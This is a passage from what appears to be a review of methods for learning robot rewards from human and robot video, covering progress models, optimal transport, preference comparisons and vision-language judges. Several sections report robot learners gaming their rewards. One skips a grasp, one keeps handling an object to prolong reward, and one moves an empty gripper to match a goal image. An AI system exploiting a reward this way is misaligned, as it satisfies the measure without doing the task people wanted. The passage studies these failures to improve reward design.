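| Time warping | 0.01 |

The second row also enforces the order, so order alone doesn't explain ORCA's lead. Giving graded credit for partial matches probably matters too.

The graded credit can also let a learner skip a step. In one task the robot has to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. A learner trained only on ORCA pushed the bottle with its arm instead, because the arm started close enough to the stick to get partial credit for the frames showing the grasp. It scored 0.46. Huey and colleagues got 1.25 by using the limited form of optimal transport for the first half of training, which makes the learner spend time on every stage.

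The learner and the demonstrator had the same body in these ten tasks, so the experiment tests only differences in timing. Huey and colleagues leave different bodies to future work and warn that the method fails if the video contains frames the learner can't reproduce. For example, the gripper can't match any frame in which the hand holds all five pens. Coverage is a product over frames, so if the gripper's best similarity to each of ten such frames were 0.1, those frames would cut its reward to a ten-billionth of what it would otherwise be. A designer could keep only the frames in which the pens are at rest, but that requires knowing which frames matter.

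Kedia, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution*, tested demonstrators that work differently from the robot. Their method, RHyME, trains a policy without a reward. It cuts recordings of the robot into short clips, uses optimal transport to find the most similar human clip for each, and joins the human clips into an artificial human demonstration. The policy then learns to predict the robot's recorded actions from that video. Joining the clips in order preserves the order of the tasks, but the matching ignores order within each clip.

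In the hardest simulated test, the demonstrator did two kitchen tasks at once and the robot had to do them one after the other. RHyME completed 53% of the demonstrated tasks, compared with 1% for an earlier method that relies on human and robot images having similar encodings. With a physical robot and ten human videos of new task combinations, RHyME completed 67% and the earlier method 33%. These scores count tasks completed in any order, so they are evidence that RHyME can handle a demonstrator who works differently from the robot, but they don't show that it keeps the steps in order.

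Kedia and colleagues also tried using cycle-consistency to choose the clips, and it did worse than optimal transport. In one failure, the starting robot frame showed the arm moving a kettle. The closest human frame showed the person moving the kettle and switching on a light at the same time, and the robot frame closest to that one showed the robot at the light. The cycle did not return to the kettle, even though the two clips contained the same tasks.

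The same thing could happen with the pens, because a video of a gripper includes a moment when two pens are in the cup, but a video of a hand that drops in all five together has no matching frame. This is a weakness in XIRL's motivating example, though perhaps not a serious one. The long stick in X-MAGICAL also moves everything at once, yet the rewards learned from mixed bodies still worked. Kedia and colleagues used the cycle penalty to judge individual pairs of clips, where one bad match can decide the outcome, while XIRL averages it over thousands of videos.

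### Translating the learner's images

*Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, by Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), takes a different approach: make the learner look like the demonstrator, then judge how it moves. Their method, XIPER, trains one network to translate images of the learner into images of the demonstrator's body. A second network learns from the demonstrations to predict the next frame from the previous 16. The reward is

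ln p(translated current image | translated previous images)

The learner gets a higher reward when its latest movement would be likely to come next in the demonstrator's videos. It also gets a bonus for exploring. Like AMP's style reward, this reward doesn't specify when each movement should happen or include an explicit goal.

Yang and colleagues tested XIPER on eight simulated tasks in which the learner was a different color from the demonstrator, and three in which it had a thicker body. They report that XIPER did best on "9/12 tasks", although they list only 11. A version without the translation step did fairly well with new colors but far worse with thicker bodies. Even a modest loss of translation quality made the learner fail completely at balancing a pole.

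However, a learner with a thicker pole could still move it much as the demonstrator did. If XIPER translated a gripper with one pen into a hand with one pen, the prediction network would assign a low probability to what followed, since the hands in its training videos always carried five pens. Translation removes the difference in appearance, but the learner must still move like the demonstrator, probably including any quirks that appear often in the videos.

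Yang and colleagues also used a reward learned from simulated demonstrations to score recordings of a real robot arm. The scores rose and fell with the true task reward, but the researchers didn't use them to train the arm.

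## Rewards for progress learned from human video, tested on physical robots

Most of the learners described so far practised in simulation, where extra attempts are easy to run. A robot that practises in the real world may get only a hundred attempts, and a reward that is wrong about one part of the task can waste all of them. Human video is an attractive source for learning rewards because Ego4D and Epic Kitchens, two public collections filmed from the camera wearer's viewpoint, already show many people opening doors and wiping counters. But these people weren't demonstrating the tasks, so they hesitate, get interrupted and do two things at once, and a reward learned from their videos has to work despite that.

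### Distance to the goal, counted in frames

Value-implicit pre-training (VIP), which Ma, Sodhani and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns such videos into a goal-distance reward. Like XIRL, it scores an image by how close its encoding is to that of a goal image. Verghese and Atkeson, in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, describe VIP and similar methods as charging 1 point for every frame until the goal. In a video that ends at frame T, frame t then has the value

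V(t) = −(T − t)

Suppose two people open a microwave at the same speed, in 100 frames. The second stops for 50 frames with her hand on the handle because someone speaks to her.

| Moment | Value without a pause | Value with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to reach | −100 | −150 |
| Hand arrives at the handle | −60 | −110 |
| Door starts to move | −60 | −60 |
| Door fully open | 0 | 0 |

The pause lowers the value of every earlier frame by 50 and leaves later frames unchanged. The frame with the hand on the handle in the second video therefore has a lower value (−110) than the frame with the untouched microwave in the first (−100), although it is closer to the goal. The frames within the pause look the same but have values from −110 to −60, so an encoder has to give them a value in between. Because the training target measures distance in time, the reward depends on the person's timing, even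 though a goal-distance reward is supposed to ignore how she did the task.

With thousands of videos, pauses spread evenly across the task mostly stretch the progress scale, which does little harm. Pauses that cluster at one point are worse, because more videos don't remove them. If most people hesitate before touching a hot pan, the progress estimate will include that hesitation. Verghese and Atkeson argue that pauses bias the reward, but they didn't test this by varying the pauses, so the size of the effect is unknown.

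### Learning only the order of frames

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, use the order of frames without counting how many lie between them. Their network gives each image a score u. Training takes pairs of frames from the same video and, whenever frame i comes after frame j, adjusts the network to raise

exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ))

A pause doesn't change the order of the frames, so the argument against VIP doesn't apply to this method. But the method handles setbacks poorly, because Yang and colleagues assume that a demonstrator always moves closer to the goal. If someone opens a drawer, closes it to let a person past and opens it again, training treats the closed drawer in the middle as closer to the goal than the open drawer before it.

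A ranking learned only from successful videos is also unreliable for images unlike any in those videos. In a simulated maze, it gave high scores to areas that no demonstration had entered. Yang and colleagues therefore add a discriminator, which plays the same role as AMP's. The full reward is

ln p + α · ln(D / (1 − D))

Here p is the ranking score converted to a number between 0 and 1, D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the image comes from a demonstration, and α is a weight. The second term rewards the learner when its images look like the demonstrations, which brings back some copying. A robot that skipped the detour around the chair could lose reward for passing through places where the demonstrator never went.

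With less than two hours of practice per task, a physical arm learned to push an object past an obstacle, open a drawer, sweep objects off a table and draw. With the discriminator alone, it left 60% of the objects on the table when sweeping and failed at the other three tasks, so the ranking clearly helped. But Yang and colleagues list the difference between human hands and robot arms as an unsolved problem. They also trained a version of the reward on 20,000 human clips from Ego4D, but didn't use it to train a robot. On four other clips, its scores rose overall when the network had the right goal image and didn't rise consistently when it had a wrong one.

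### Predicting how the object will move next

Verghese and Atkeson trained a robot with a reward that does come from human video. The "human preference" in their title is the movement that a demonstrator would probably produce next. It doesn't refer to people comparing or rating attempts. They call the method Motion Prediction Reward, and it works as follows:

1. Collect videos of the task from Ego4D and Epic Kitchens.
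2. Use existing software to outline the relevant object and follow a grid of 1,024 points across the image. Subtract the average movement of the background, which removes much of the camera's own motion.
3. Train a network to predict where each point will be in the next frame. Its inputs are the current and previous images, the positions of the points, and the fraction of the video that has elapsed.
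4. Film the robot's attempt and compare each point's predicted movement, a, with its observed movement, b.

The score for each point is

max(0, a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖))

This is the cosine of the angle between the two movements, with negative values set to zero. A point that moves in the predicted direction scores 1, one that is 60 degrees off scores 0.5, and one that is 90 degrees or more off scores 0. The program combines the scores of the points on the object into a reward between 0 and 1. Because the formula divides by the length of each movement, the reward per step is the same whether a door swings slowly or fast.

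A demonstrator's pause has much less effect here than in VIP. The researchers remove complete standstills by dropping any training frame in which no point moves by at least half a pixel. An odd movement affects only the prediction for that moment, not the values of earlier frames. The elapsed fraction is an exception, because a long pause near the end of a video can make every earlier frame appear to come sooner in the task. This probably matters little, since the image already shows whether the door is open.

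The reward depends on which way the object moves, not on the person's hand. It therefore belongs near the object trajectory on the range from copying to completion, except that it is learned from many people's movements instead of following one person's path. This should dilute individual quirks, but it causes a problem when people move the object differently. If half of them carry the cup around the left of the chair and half around the right, the network's training favours the average of the two directions, which points straight at the chair. Both sensible routes then earn less than full reward. Verghese and Atkeson also tried a diffusion model, a kind of network that can represent several possible movements. Its predictions were more accurate, but they judged it too slow.

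With the first version of the reward, the robot kept handling the object instead of finishing, because completing the task ended the attempt and its chance to collect more reward. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting 1 at every step, so that taking longer lowers the total. For example, 50 steps that each score 0.6 now add up to −20 instead of 30, and 100 such steps add up to −40 instead of 60. But a step in which the object stays still now scores −1. The method therefore penalizes the robot for pausing, even to steady a full cup, though it largely ignores the demonstrator's pauses.

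### An hour of practice on three tasks

For each task, Verghese and Atkeson collected ten demonstrations on the robot by remote control and trained a starting policy to imitate them. They then froze that policy and used reinforcement learning to add corrections of limited size. The robot practised for 100 attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. They trained three times with each reward and tested each final policy 20 times.

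| Task | Starting policy | VIP | Motion Prediction Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 45% | 23.3% ± 32.1 | 76.7% ± 20.8 |
| Folding a cloth | 45% | 8.3% ± 14.4 | 73.3% ± 7.6 |
| Wiping a counter | 40% | 21.7% ± 10.4 | 56.7% ± 12.6 |

With 20 tests, the success rate of each run must be a multiple of 5%. If the spread is the standard deviation across the three runs, only one set of results fits each average and spread:

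| Task | VIP, each run | Motion Prediction Reward, each run |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 0%, 10%, 60% | 60%, 70%, 100% |
| Folding a cloth | 0%, 0%, 25% | 65%, 75%, 80% |
| Wiping a counter | 10%, 25%, 30% | 45%, 55%, 70% |

All nine runs with Motion Prediction Reward finished above the starting policy, while eight of the nine VIP runs finished below it. The exception was a microwave run that reached 60%, so VIP's reward can teach the microwave task, but unreliably. The evidence for wiping is weaker because the lowest run with Motion Prediction Reward succeeded 9 times out of 20, compared with 8 for the starting policy, and that difference could easily be chance.

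Part of VIP's problem was probably too little practice. In simulation, where learners had 300,000 steps instead of about 15,000, VIP did about as well as Motion Prediction Reward at opening a cabinet, but it still did worse at opening a microwave.

The two methods also differ in several ways. VIP is a single general model that gets a goal image for each task. The motion predictor was trained on videos of one task and used separate software to outline the relevant object. When Verghese and Atkeson removed the outlines, the reward became noisier and a simulated robot learned more slowly. We therefore can't tell how much of the lead comes from predicting one step at a time and how much from the outlines. The trials also don't show that pauses in human video caused VIP's weaker results.

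### Reward for going through the motions

Two of VIP's failures suggest a different cause. In one microwave attempt, the robot missed the handle and pulled back anyway. VIP still gave it some reward, and the learner's estimate of its future reward stayed moderately high after the miss. Motion Prediction Reward gave the attempt no reward, because the microwave hadn't moved.

In the cloth task, the goal image showed the gripper above two stacked corners. In one VIP run, the robot learned to skip the first corner, move its empty gripper straight to the opposite corner and stop there. The arm's position matched the goal image, but the cloth was still flat.

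A goal-distance reward allows this when its features give too much weight to the arm. Suppose the arm's position accounts for 80% of the squared distance between the first image and the goal, and the cloth accounts for 20%. Moving an empty gripper to its final place then removes 80% of the penalty. Folding the cloth would remove all of it, so the reward is correct in the sense we used for the plate in the dish rack. But the robot can find the empty-gripper motion within a few attempts, and it then has to go back and pick up the corner to remove the remaining penalty.

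VIP's reward can fail this way even though it has no term for the person's motion, unlike the tracking reward that DeepMimic's character earned by hopping instead of flipping. In successful videos, whenever the cloth ends up folded, the hand has also ended up above the far corner, so an encoder can use either one to judge how close the video is to its end. Verghese and Atkeson likewise suggest that videos containing mostly successes make it harder to recognize an attempt that only looks right.

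A reward meant to measure progress toward the goal can therefore reward the demonstrator's motions even when they don't produce the result, depending on which image features it measures. A designer can check for this before training by filming a few staged failures, such as a gripper making the whole folding movement without the cloth, and scoring them with the reward.

### Scoring mistakes and recoveries

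Newer progress models try to tell real advances from elapsed time. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey from July, criticize training labels that make progress rise steadily with time. Careful alignment may take a while with little visible change, and completing a step may produce a sudden jump. They also point out that a test on clean, successful videos can't separate progress from elapsed time, since both increase throughout. The survey reviews other groups' methods and has no measurements of its own, but three other papers from 2026 give figures on imperfect work:

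- Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, locate an attempt along one successful reference video.
- Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, published in October, present a benchmark called ReSTEP, with labelled mistakes, and a model called REMORA.
- Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, train a model on labels that mark careless and failed work.

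Their main tests use robot recordings, so the tests are evidence about how to score imperfect work, not about learning from people. Suppose a task has four equal stages, and the robot drops a bottle halfway through the third. The error lasts a fifth of the stage, and then the robot picks up the bottle and finishes the stage. The table compares the progress each system would ideally assign.

| System | Just before the drop | After the drop | End of the stage |
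|---|---|---|---|
| RARM | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| ReSTEP | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Grana | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

All three end at 0.75, as they would for a clean attempt. If the reward is the change in progress and there is no discount, the drop and the recovery cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so the corrected attempt earns the same total reward as the clean one. These scores show which steps helped and which hurt, but they don't by themselves make the learner prefer an attempt without mistakes.

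**RARM** compares the robot's last few frames with every short clip in the reference and uses the position of the best match as the robot's progress. It accepts a match only if it is nearly as good as the reference's match with itself. Each new high in accepted progress earns 1 point. Pausing or moving backwards loses none of these points, and repeating earlier progress earns nothing. In simulation, however, Yang and colleagues also subtract 0.5 points per time step and add 5 for success, so a pause of ten time steps loses as many points as success adds.

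RARM gives the same reward for each new high, however large, so it can also reward a quirk in the reference. If the reference goes around the chair, a robot that cuts straight across skips the clips of the detour and earns fewer points.

Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. Under each model, an attempt earned a point whenever its progress score reached a new high. With RARM, the failed attempt earned 0.50 times as much as the successful one. The ratio was 0.82 for VIP and 0.84 to 0.97 for three models built on vision-language models. When RARM ran without its check on match quality, the failed attempt earned 1.89 times as much as the successful one. These ratios come from a single pair of attempts, so we can't tell how typical they are.

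They also pushed the simulated arm aside mid-attempt, which tests the trained policies instead of the scores. Policies trained with RARM succeeded in 95.6% of attempts without a push, 78.9% after a 10-centimetre push and 48.2% after a 20-centimetre one. With RoboMeter, a general-purpose reward model, the rates were 48.8%, 34.7% and 23.7%. RARM already led without a push, and the 20-centimetre push cut both success rates by about half. After 90 practice attempts with RARM, a physical robot with two arms succeeded at folding clothes 25 times in 30, compared with 7 for a reward given only for success. The reference for this task was one of the robot's own successful attempts.

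**ReSTEP** contains 3,156 robot recordings of parcel handling and medicine-bottle scanning, all of which end in success. Its labels mark the stages and any errors, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Wang and colleagues use these labels to build a training target that rises evenly through a stage, falls during a labelled error, and then rises more steeply so that it still reaches its end-of-stage value on time. The fall depends mainly on how long the error lasts, so a dropped bottle and an empty grasp of the same length usually lower the target by the same amount. The target also rises evenly through slow or clumsy work with no labelled error, as it does through clean work.

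Wang and colleagues also note that a common test, which compares a model's scores with the order of the frames, penalizes a model for correctly lowering its score after a mistake. They instead compare the scores with targets of their own. On the bottle task, REMORA had an average error of 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an earlier model, SARM, had an average error of 0.035. But SARM ranked the moments more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against REMORA's 0.959.

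These averages are weak evidence of the error during mistakes, because only 26 of the 316 test recordings contain a mistake. The paper doesn't report that error separately, and the researchers didn't train a policy on the scores.

**Grana** makes the finest distinctions. People mark where each subtask ends and which stretches are "suboptimal", such as holding a screw out of line, or "regressed", such as dropping it. The target progress value rises more slowly during suboptimal stretches. Dropping the screw resets progress on the current subtask to zero but doesn't affect progress from finished subtasks.

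To test these labels, Cao and colleagues retrained RoboMeter with them. They measured how often it scored a well-executed moment above a poorly executed one from the same subtask in another attempt, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also measured how often its score fell and recovered around a labelled failure.

| RoboMeter's training | Better work scored higher: airplane / car | Fall and recovery detected: airplane / car |
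|---|---|---|
| As released | 69.0% / 44.5% | 57.9% / 68.5% |
| Retrained on its original kind of target | 63.9% / 76.0% | 59.7% / 49.3% |
| Retrained on Grana's targets | 83.8% / 87.0% | 70.2% / 84.9% |

The tasks are assembling a model airplane and a model car. Before retraining on Grana's targets, RoboMeter did slightly worse than chance at recognizing better work on the car. The second measure is less informative by itself, because random scores can also do well on it.

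Cao and colleagues also use progress in a way that avoids the cancelling. They train a policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those that raised the progress score. A careless stretch then has less influence even if the attempt ends well. In their second round of training, all 12 newly collected attempts were successes, so a reward for completion alone would have treated them as equal. Weighting by progress raised success from 50% to 75% on the airplane and from 42% to 67% on the car. With 12 tests per policy, each gain is only three extra successes, so this is suggestive evidence that how a robot succeeds provides useful information beyond the fact that it succeeded.

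## Adding judgements of attempts to rewards learned from video

Grana's labels came from people who watched recordings of the robot and marked the careless stretches. This is one form of attempt-level feedback, in which people or models rate or compare the learner's attempts, or long stretches of them. The video shows one way to carry the cup, and the learner's attempts depart from it in many ways. A judge can say which departures matter, which the demonstration alone can't show. For example, a judge can accept an attempt that cuts straight past the chair but mark down one that tips the cup.

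Judgements of attempts can also correct for demonstrations that don't show what people want. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, cite a finding that people want autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they do themselves. A car that copied these people's driving perfectly would be too aggressive for them.

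How much the feedback helps depends on the question. Suppose a judge watches two robots deliver the cup (the ratings are invented):

| Question | Straight route, finger down, cup level | Detour, finger raised, cup tilted |
|---|---|---|
| How closely does this resemble the video, from 1 to 5? | 2 | 4 |
| Which attempt is better? | Preferred | Not preferred |
| Is anything wrong with how the robot did it? | No | Yes, it tilted the cup |

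Rating how closely an attempt resembles the video works like a tracking reward, so it also rewards copying the video's quirks. Asking which attempt is better, or what is wrong with an attempt, lets the judge use knowledge of the task. But someone choosing the better attempt may look only at whether the cup arrived, while asking about faults draws attention to how the robot carried it.

### Rating how closely a clip resembles the video

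Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, trained a simulated one-legged robot, called a hopper, to do a backflip. People watched a 0.3-second clip of the demonstration next to the matching clip of the hopper and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. A network learned to predict these ratings, and its predictions became the reward.

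The network has two branches. One passes the video frames through an existing image-recognition network, and the other takes in the hopper's state and motor commands. Further layers combine their outputs and pick one of the five ratings. People keep rating new clips while the hopper practises, so the network also trains on the better movements that appear later.

Gandhi and colleagues chose the network's design using ratings for 400 pairs of clips in which the hopper moved at random, with 200 pairs for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The design they chose matched the human rating on 42% of the test pairs. Random guessing would match 20%, but a network that always predicted 1 might also have done fairly well, because random movement seldom looks like a backflip and most ratings were therefore low. For ratings of 4 and 5, which matter most once the hopper improves, the F1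 score was only 0.23. Only about 8% of predictions were off by three or four points.

This was accurate enough to be useful. After 350 ratings, the hopper did two backflips in eight seconds, as many as the hopper in the demonstration video. A hopper trained without the video, on 350 comparisons of its own clips, did one. Gandhi and colleagues report only the best result for each method, so the comparison is weak evidence that the video helped.

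They also used a YouTube video of a person doing a backflip. The hopper learned a backflip from it after 365 ratings. The evidence for this is a series of still frames, with no score. Retargeting would be difficult here because a one-legged hopper has no obvious counterpart for most human joints. But a person can judge whether the two movements look alike without matching up the joints.

The short clips are easy to rate, but they can't show a whole attempt. An eight-second video contains about 27 clips, and a rater who sees only one can't tell whether the hopper landed or how many times it flipped. The total reward adds up the predicted ratings for matching moments, so it still compares the attempt with the demonstration at the same times, as tracking does. Gandhi and colleagues also note that a rater can't point to the part of the demonstration where the hopper went wrong.

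### Comparing whole attempts

XIRL, the goal-distance method for learners with different bodies, defines the goal by averaging the demonstrations' final frames, so it assumes that every demonstration succeeds. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) tested what happens when many demonstrations fail and whether feedback can help.

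They used the debris-sweeping task from the XIRL experiments. They added random actions to trained policies and collected 200 attempts from each of three bodies, with equal numbers getting zero, one, two and three pieces into the zone. The fourth body, the medium stick, then learned from the resulting reward.

One of their methods learns from comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into the probability that a judge prefers attempt A to attempt B:

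P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the sums of a reward network's scores for all the frames in attempts A and B. If R_A is 2 and R_B is 1, the predicted probability that the judge chooses A is 73%. This probability depends only on the difference between the sums, so 102 and 101 also give 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the judge's choice, so it is 0.31 if she chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Choices with a lower predicted probability therefore change the network's scores more.

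A second method sorts the attempts into 18 groups by quality and applies XIRL's cycle-consistency training within each group, so the encoder never has to align a failure with a success. A third method trains the encoder on ranked sets of three attempts.

| Demonstrations and feedback | Judgements | Pairs ranked correctly | Policy trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only, XIRL | None | 84% | Consistently pushed in all three pieces |
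| Mixed, XIRL | None | 75% | Couldn't get one piece close to the zone |
| Mixed, comparisons | 5,000 | 85% | Much better, but behind XIRL with successes only |
| Mixed, quality groups | About 600 | 71% | Slightly worse than with comparisons |
| Mixed, ranked triplets | 128,000 | 67% | Poor |

Feedback recovered much of the loss, but not all. The reward learned from comparisons rose in steps as pieces entered the zone and gave little guidance in between. The policy learned to sweep in as many pieces as it could with one push, then had little incentive to go back for the rest. XIRL's reward from successful videos, by contrast, kept rising even while the learner moved away from the zone to fetch another piece. In the plate experiment, a demonstration helped in a similar way, by showing a useful intermediate step.

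The table also shows that ranking recorded attempts correctly doesn't guarantee a useful reward. The reward learned from quality groups ranked fewer pairs correctly than XIRL did with mixed demonstrations, but the policy trained with it was far better. Mattson and colleagues suggest that XIRL gave high rewards near the end of failed attempts because its training drew all the final frames together, whether or not the attempt had succeeded.

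They didn't test a simpler use of feedback. About 150 of the 600 mixed attempts were full successes. A judge could have picked these out with 600 yes-or-no answers, and XIRL could have learned from those successes alone.

A program computed all of these judgements from the share of debris in the zone, so they were perfectly consistent and unaffected by manner. They also had 18 levels of quality, a much finer scale than the five-point one that Mattson and colleagues suggest for people. The experiment shows that feedback can compensate for failed demonstrations, but it doesn't test whether feedback can separate quirks from wanted manner.

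### Preferences about order

Adding up scores for single frames limits which preferences a reward can represent. In the earlier button task, for example, touching red, green and blue in order earns the same total as touching them in reverse:

r(red) + r(green) + r(blue) = r(blue) + r(green) + r(red)

The predicted preference is then 50%, no matter how many judges choose the correct order. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because no set of frame scores can fit them.

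The reward can represent the order in which the robot touches the buttons if the state records which ones it has already touched, or if touching a button leaves on a light that the camera can see. A network that takes the whole attempt so far as input can also represent the order. A preference for level cups is easier to represent, because the network can give a low score to every frame with a tilted cup. Speed is between the two in difficulty, because judging it takes two successive images rather than one.

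### Teaching the encoder what people care about

Judgements can also change what the encoder represents. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot carrying a coffee mug, which may take into account the mug's orientation or the efficiency of its own movement. They argue that researchers should explicitly train a robot's internal representation to reflect what people care about. If judges prefer attempts that keep the mug level, for example, training on their answers can teach the encoder to represent tilt, which XIRL's training may leave out.

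In *What Matters to You?* (2023), Tian, Xu and colleagues formally define this goal, alignment, as the degree to which the robot's encoding of an image matches the person's internal one. Nobody can observe a person's internal encoding directly, so the definition is based on which videos in a set of three are more alike. According to Mattson and colleagues, Tian and colleagues showed that an encoder trained this way with one body can transfer to another. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) also uses human preferences to align a robot's visual encoding, and contrasts this with earlier methods that needed a hand-made list of features or worked only with simple states such as positions.

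The ranked triplets in the debris experiment were a version of this idea. Mattson and colleagues say the triplets may have produced poor results because the demonstrations were of mixed quality, or because their version measured the distance between encodings differently from the original.

The way they used rankings may also have contributed. Their training treats the best two of three attempts as similar and the worst as different. If the attempts sweep in three pieces, one piece and none, training pulls the one-piece attempt towards the complete success, even though its result is closer to the failure. Asking which attempts are alike would avoid this, but that is a different question from which is better.

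### Starting from a demonstration

Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to reduce the number of comparisons a person has to make. People gave these demonstrations by remote control, not video, but the same approach could work with video if software can measure the relevant features.

The reward is a weighted sum of features a designer has listed. For a reaching task, these are the gripper's distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle. The demonstration makes some combinations of weights more probable than others, and each comparison narrows the range further. In three simulated tasks, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave as accurate an estimate of the weights as 20 to 35 comparisons alone. On the reaching task, three demonstrations worked less well than one. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of the demonstrations,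 which are hard to give for this task.

Fifteen people then trained a physical robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used two methods, one with five demonstrations and the other with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged the robot trained with comparisons to be significantly better at the task. With demonstrations alone, some robots never tried to reach the goal, because the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the block.

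The participants didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use, though. The program needed about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, or about 11 minutes for all 15, and one participant found the comparison questions hard to understand.

DemPref can learn a preference about how a task is done, such as keeping the arm low, because the designer has listed height as a feature. Listing the features also leaves only three weights to learn, so 15 comparisons can be enough.

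A variant of DemPref includes the demonstration as an option in the first comparison, then carries the person's favorite from each round into the next. In simulation, this helped more when the demonstration was poor. Someone who filmed herself carrying the cup around the chair could use this approach to choose a robot's direct route over her own detour.

### Asking a model to find faults

*Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a vision-language model could find faults in tasks that ended successfully, such as a robot handing over scissors with the blades pointing at the person. The researchers collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks, mostly by having a person operate a grabber that looks like a robot gripper. From these they made 114 test cases, each with a faulty performance and a good one.

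They gave GPT-4V the instruction and up to 30 frames from each video, and asked it to list any undesirable behavior. In a second test, a person checked whether each event in the model's criticisms had happened and told the model which ones hadn't.

| Measure | GPT-4V alone | With a person's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults found (recall) | 69% | 63% |
| Criticisms that were valid (precision) | 62% | 98% |
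| Faulty videos flagged | 93% | 78% |
| Good videos wrongly flagged | 94% | 2% |

Without the checks, GPT-4V flagged good videos as often as faulty ones, so its judgements of whether an attempt had a fault were almost useless. Its recall and precision were fairly good, but they were measured only on the faulty videos. Most of its errors were descriptions of events that hadn't happened.

The model often missed faults in the video frames, though it seemed able to judge what counts as a fault. When Guan and colleagues replaced the frames with a written account of the video, GPT-4 found and explained the fault in 110 of the 114 cases. That test was easier because the account's writer had already picked out the relevant events.

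Comparing two videos worked better than judging one. GPT-4V picked the good performance over the faulty one 96% of the time. But when neither video was better, it nearly always picked one anyway, reporting a tie in only 4% of pairs made from a good video and its mirror image, and in none of the pairs that shared the same fault. Random false preferences would mostly add noise to a reward learned from comparisons, but a consistent one, such as always preferring the gripper to enter from the left, would teach the robot a quirk that no demonstrator had shown.

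In a small trial with a physical robot arm, a language model rewrote the robot's control program in response to GPT-4V's criticisms. After about five rounds, the robot had learned to grip bread without squashing it. GPT-4V's criticism that sauce had dripped from a spoon did not include the cause, and the new program moved the spoon along a different path instead of letting it drip over the jar first.

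Guan and colleagues ran these tests in January 2024, and vision-language models have changed a lot since then, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. The test design is still useful because it includes good performances. Without them, a model that criticized every video would appear good at finding faults.

### RoboMeter: progress, success and comparisons in one model

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds comparisons between videos to a general-purpose progress model. The model, which the tests of RARM and Grana also used, starts from an existing vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters. Its training set has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot body, along with videos of people. Given an instruction and one video, it estimates progress and success at each frame. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction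 better.

Training adds up a penalty for errors in each of the three outputs. The progress target rises evenly with time in successful recordings, as in the progress models in the previous section. Failed recordings usually have no progress labels, so Liang and colleagues learn from them through comparisons, which they generate automatically in three ways:

- A success beats a failure at the same task, and a recording with a higher progress score beats one with a lower score.
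- A recording of the requested task beats a recording of a different task.
- A recording played forwards beats a version in which part of it runs backwards.

They tested the effect on 976 recordings from settings that weren't in the training data. They measured agreement with the true order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Correlation of progress with time in successes | Agreement with the true order of attempts |
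|---|---|---|
| Progress without comparisons | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first measure hardly changes, which supports the criticism that tests on clean, successful videos reveal little about a progress model. The second doubles, so comparisons made a large difference even without failed recordings.

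On a physical arm, practice with RoboMeter's reward raised an existing policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes. Practice with RoboReward, an earlier general-purpose model, raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts, and the two models differ in training data as well as method, so these results don't isolate the effect of the comparisons.

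RoboMeter's reward at each moment depends on the attempt so far, so in principle it can reflect the order of events, unlike a sum of single-frame scores. But the model receives only eight frames spread across the attempt so far. In a 30-second carry, they would be about four seconds apart, so a brief tilt could easily fall between them. Liang and colleagues also note that the model can't detect contact forces or grip stability until their effects become visible.

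The larger limitation for our purposes is that the comparisons rank attempts by how much of the task they complete. Two successful carries, one with the cup level and one with it tilted, have the same progress score, so training never ranks one above the other. A designer could add such pairs with labels for how the task was done. Retraining with Grana's labels made RoboMeter much better at recognizing careful work, which suggests that the model can learn such distinctions.

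RoboMeter can also miss plain failures when success depends on small details. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on precise tasks. RoboMeter classified all 30 successful attempts correctly but only 6 of 30 failures. Its progress score fell in 69% of the short stretches that people had marked as mistakes within successful attempts. The test comes from the developers of a competing method, which scored higher on both failures and mistakes, but it shows that good average results don't guarantee a reliable judge for a new task.

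### What judgements cost and what they leave out

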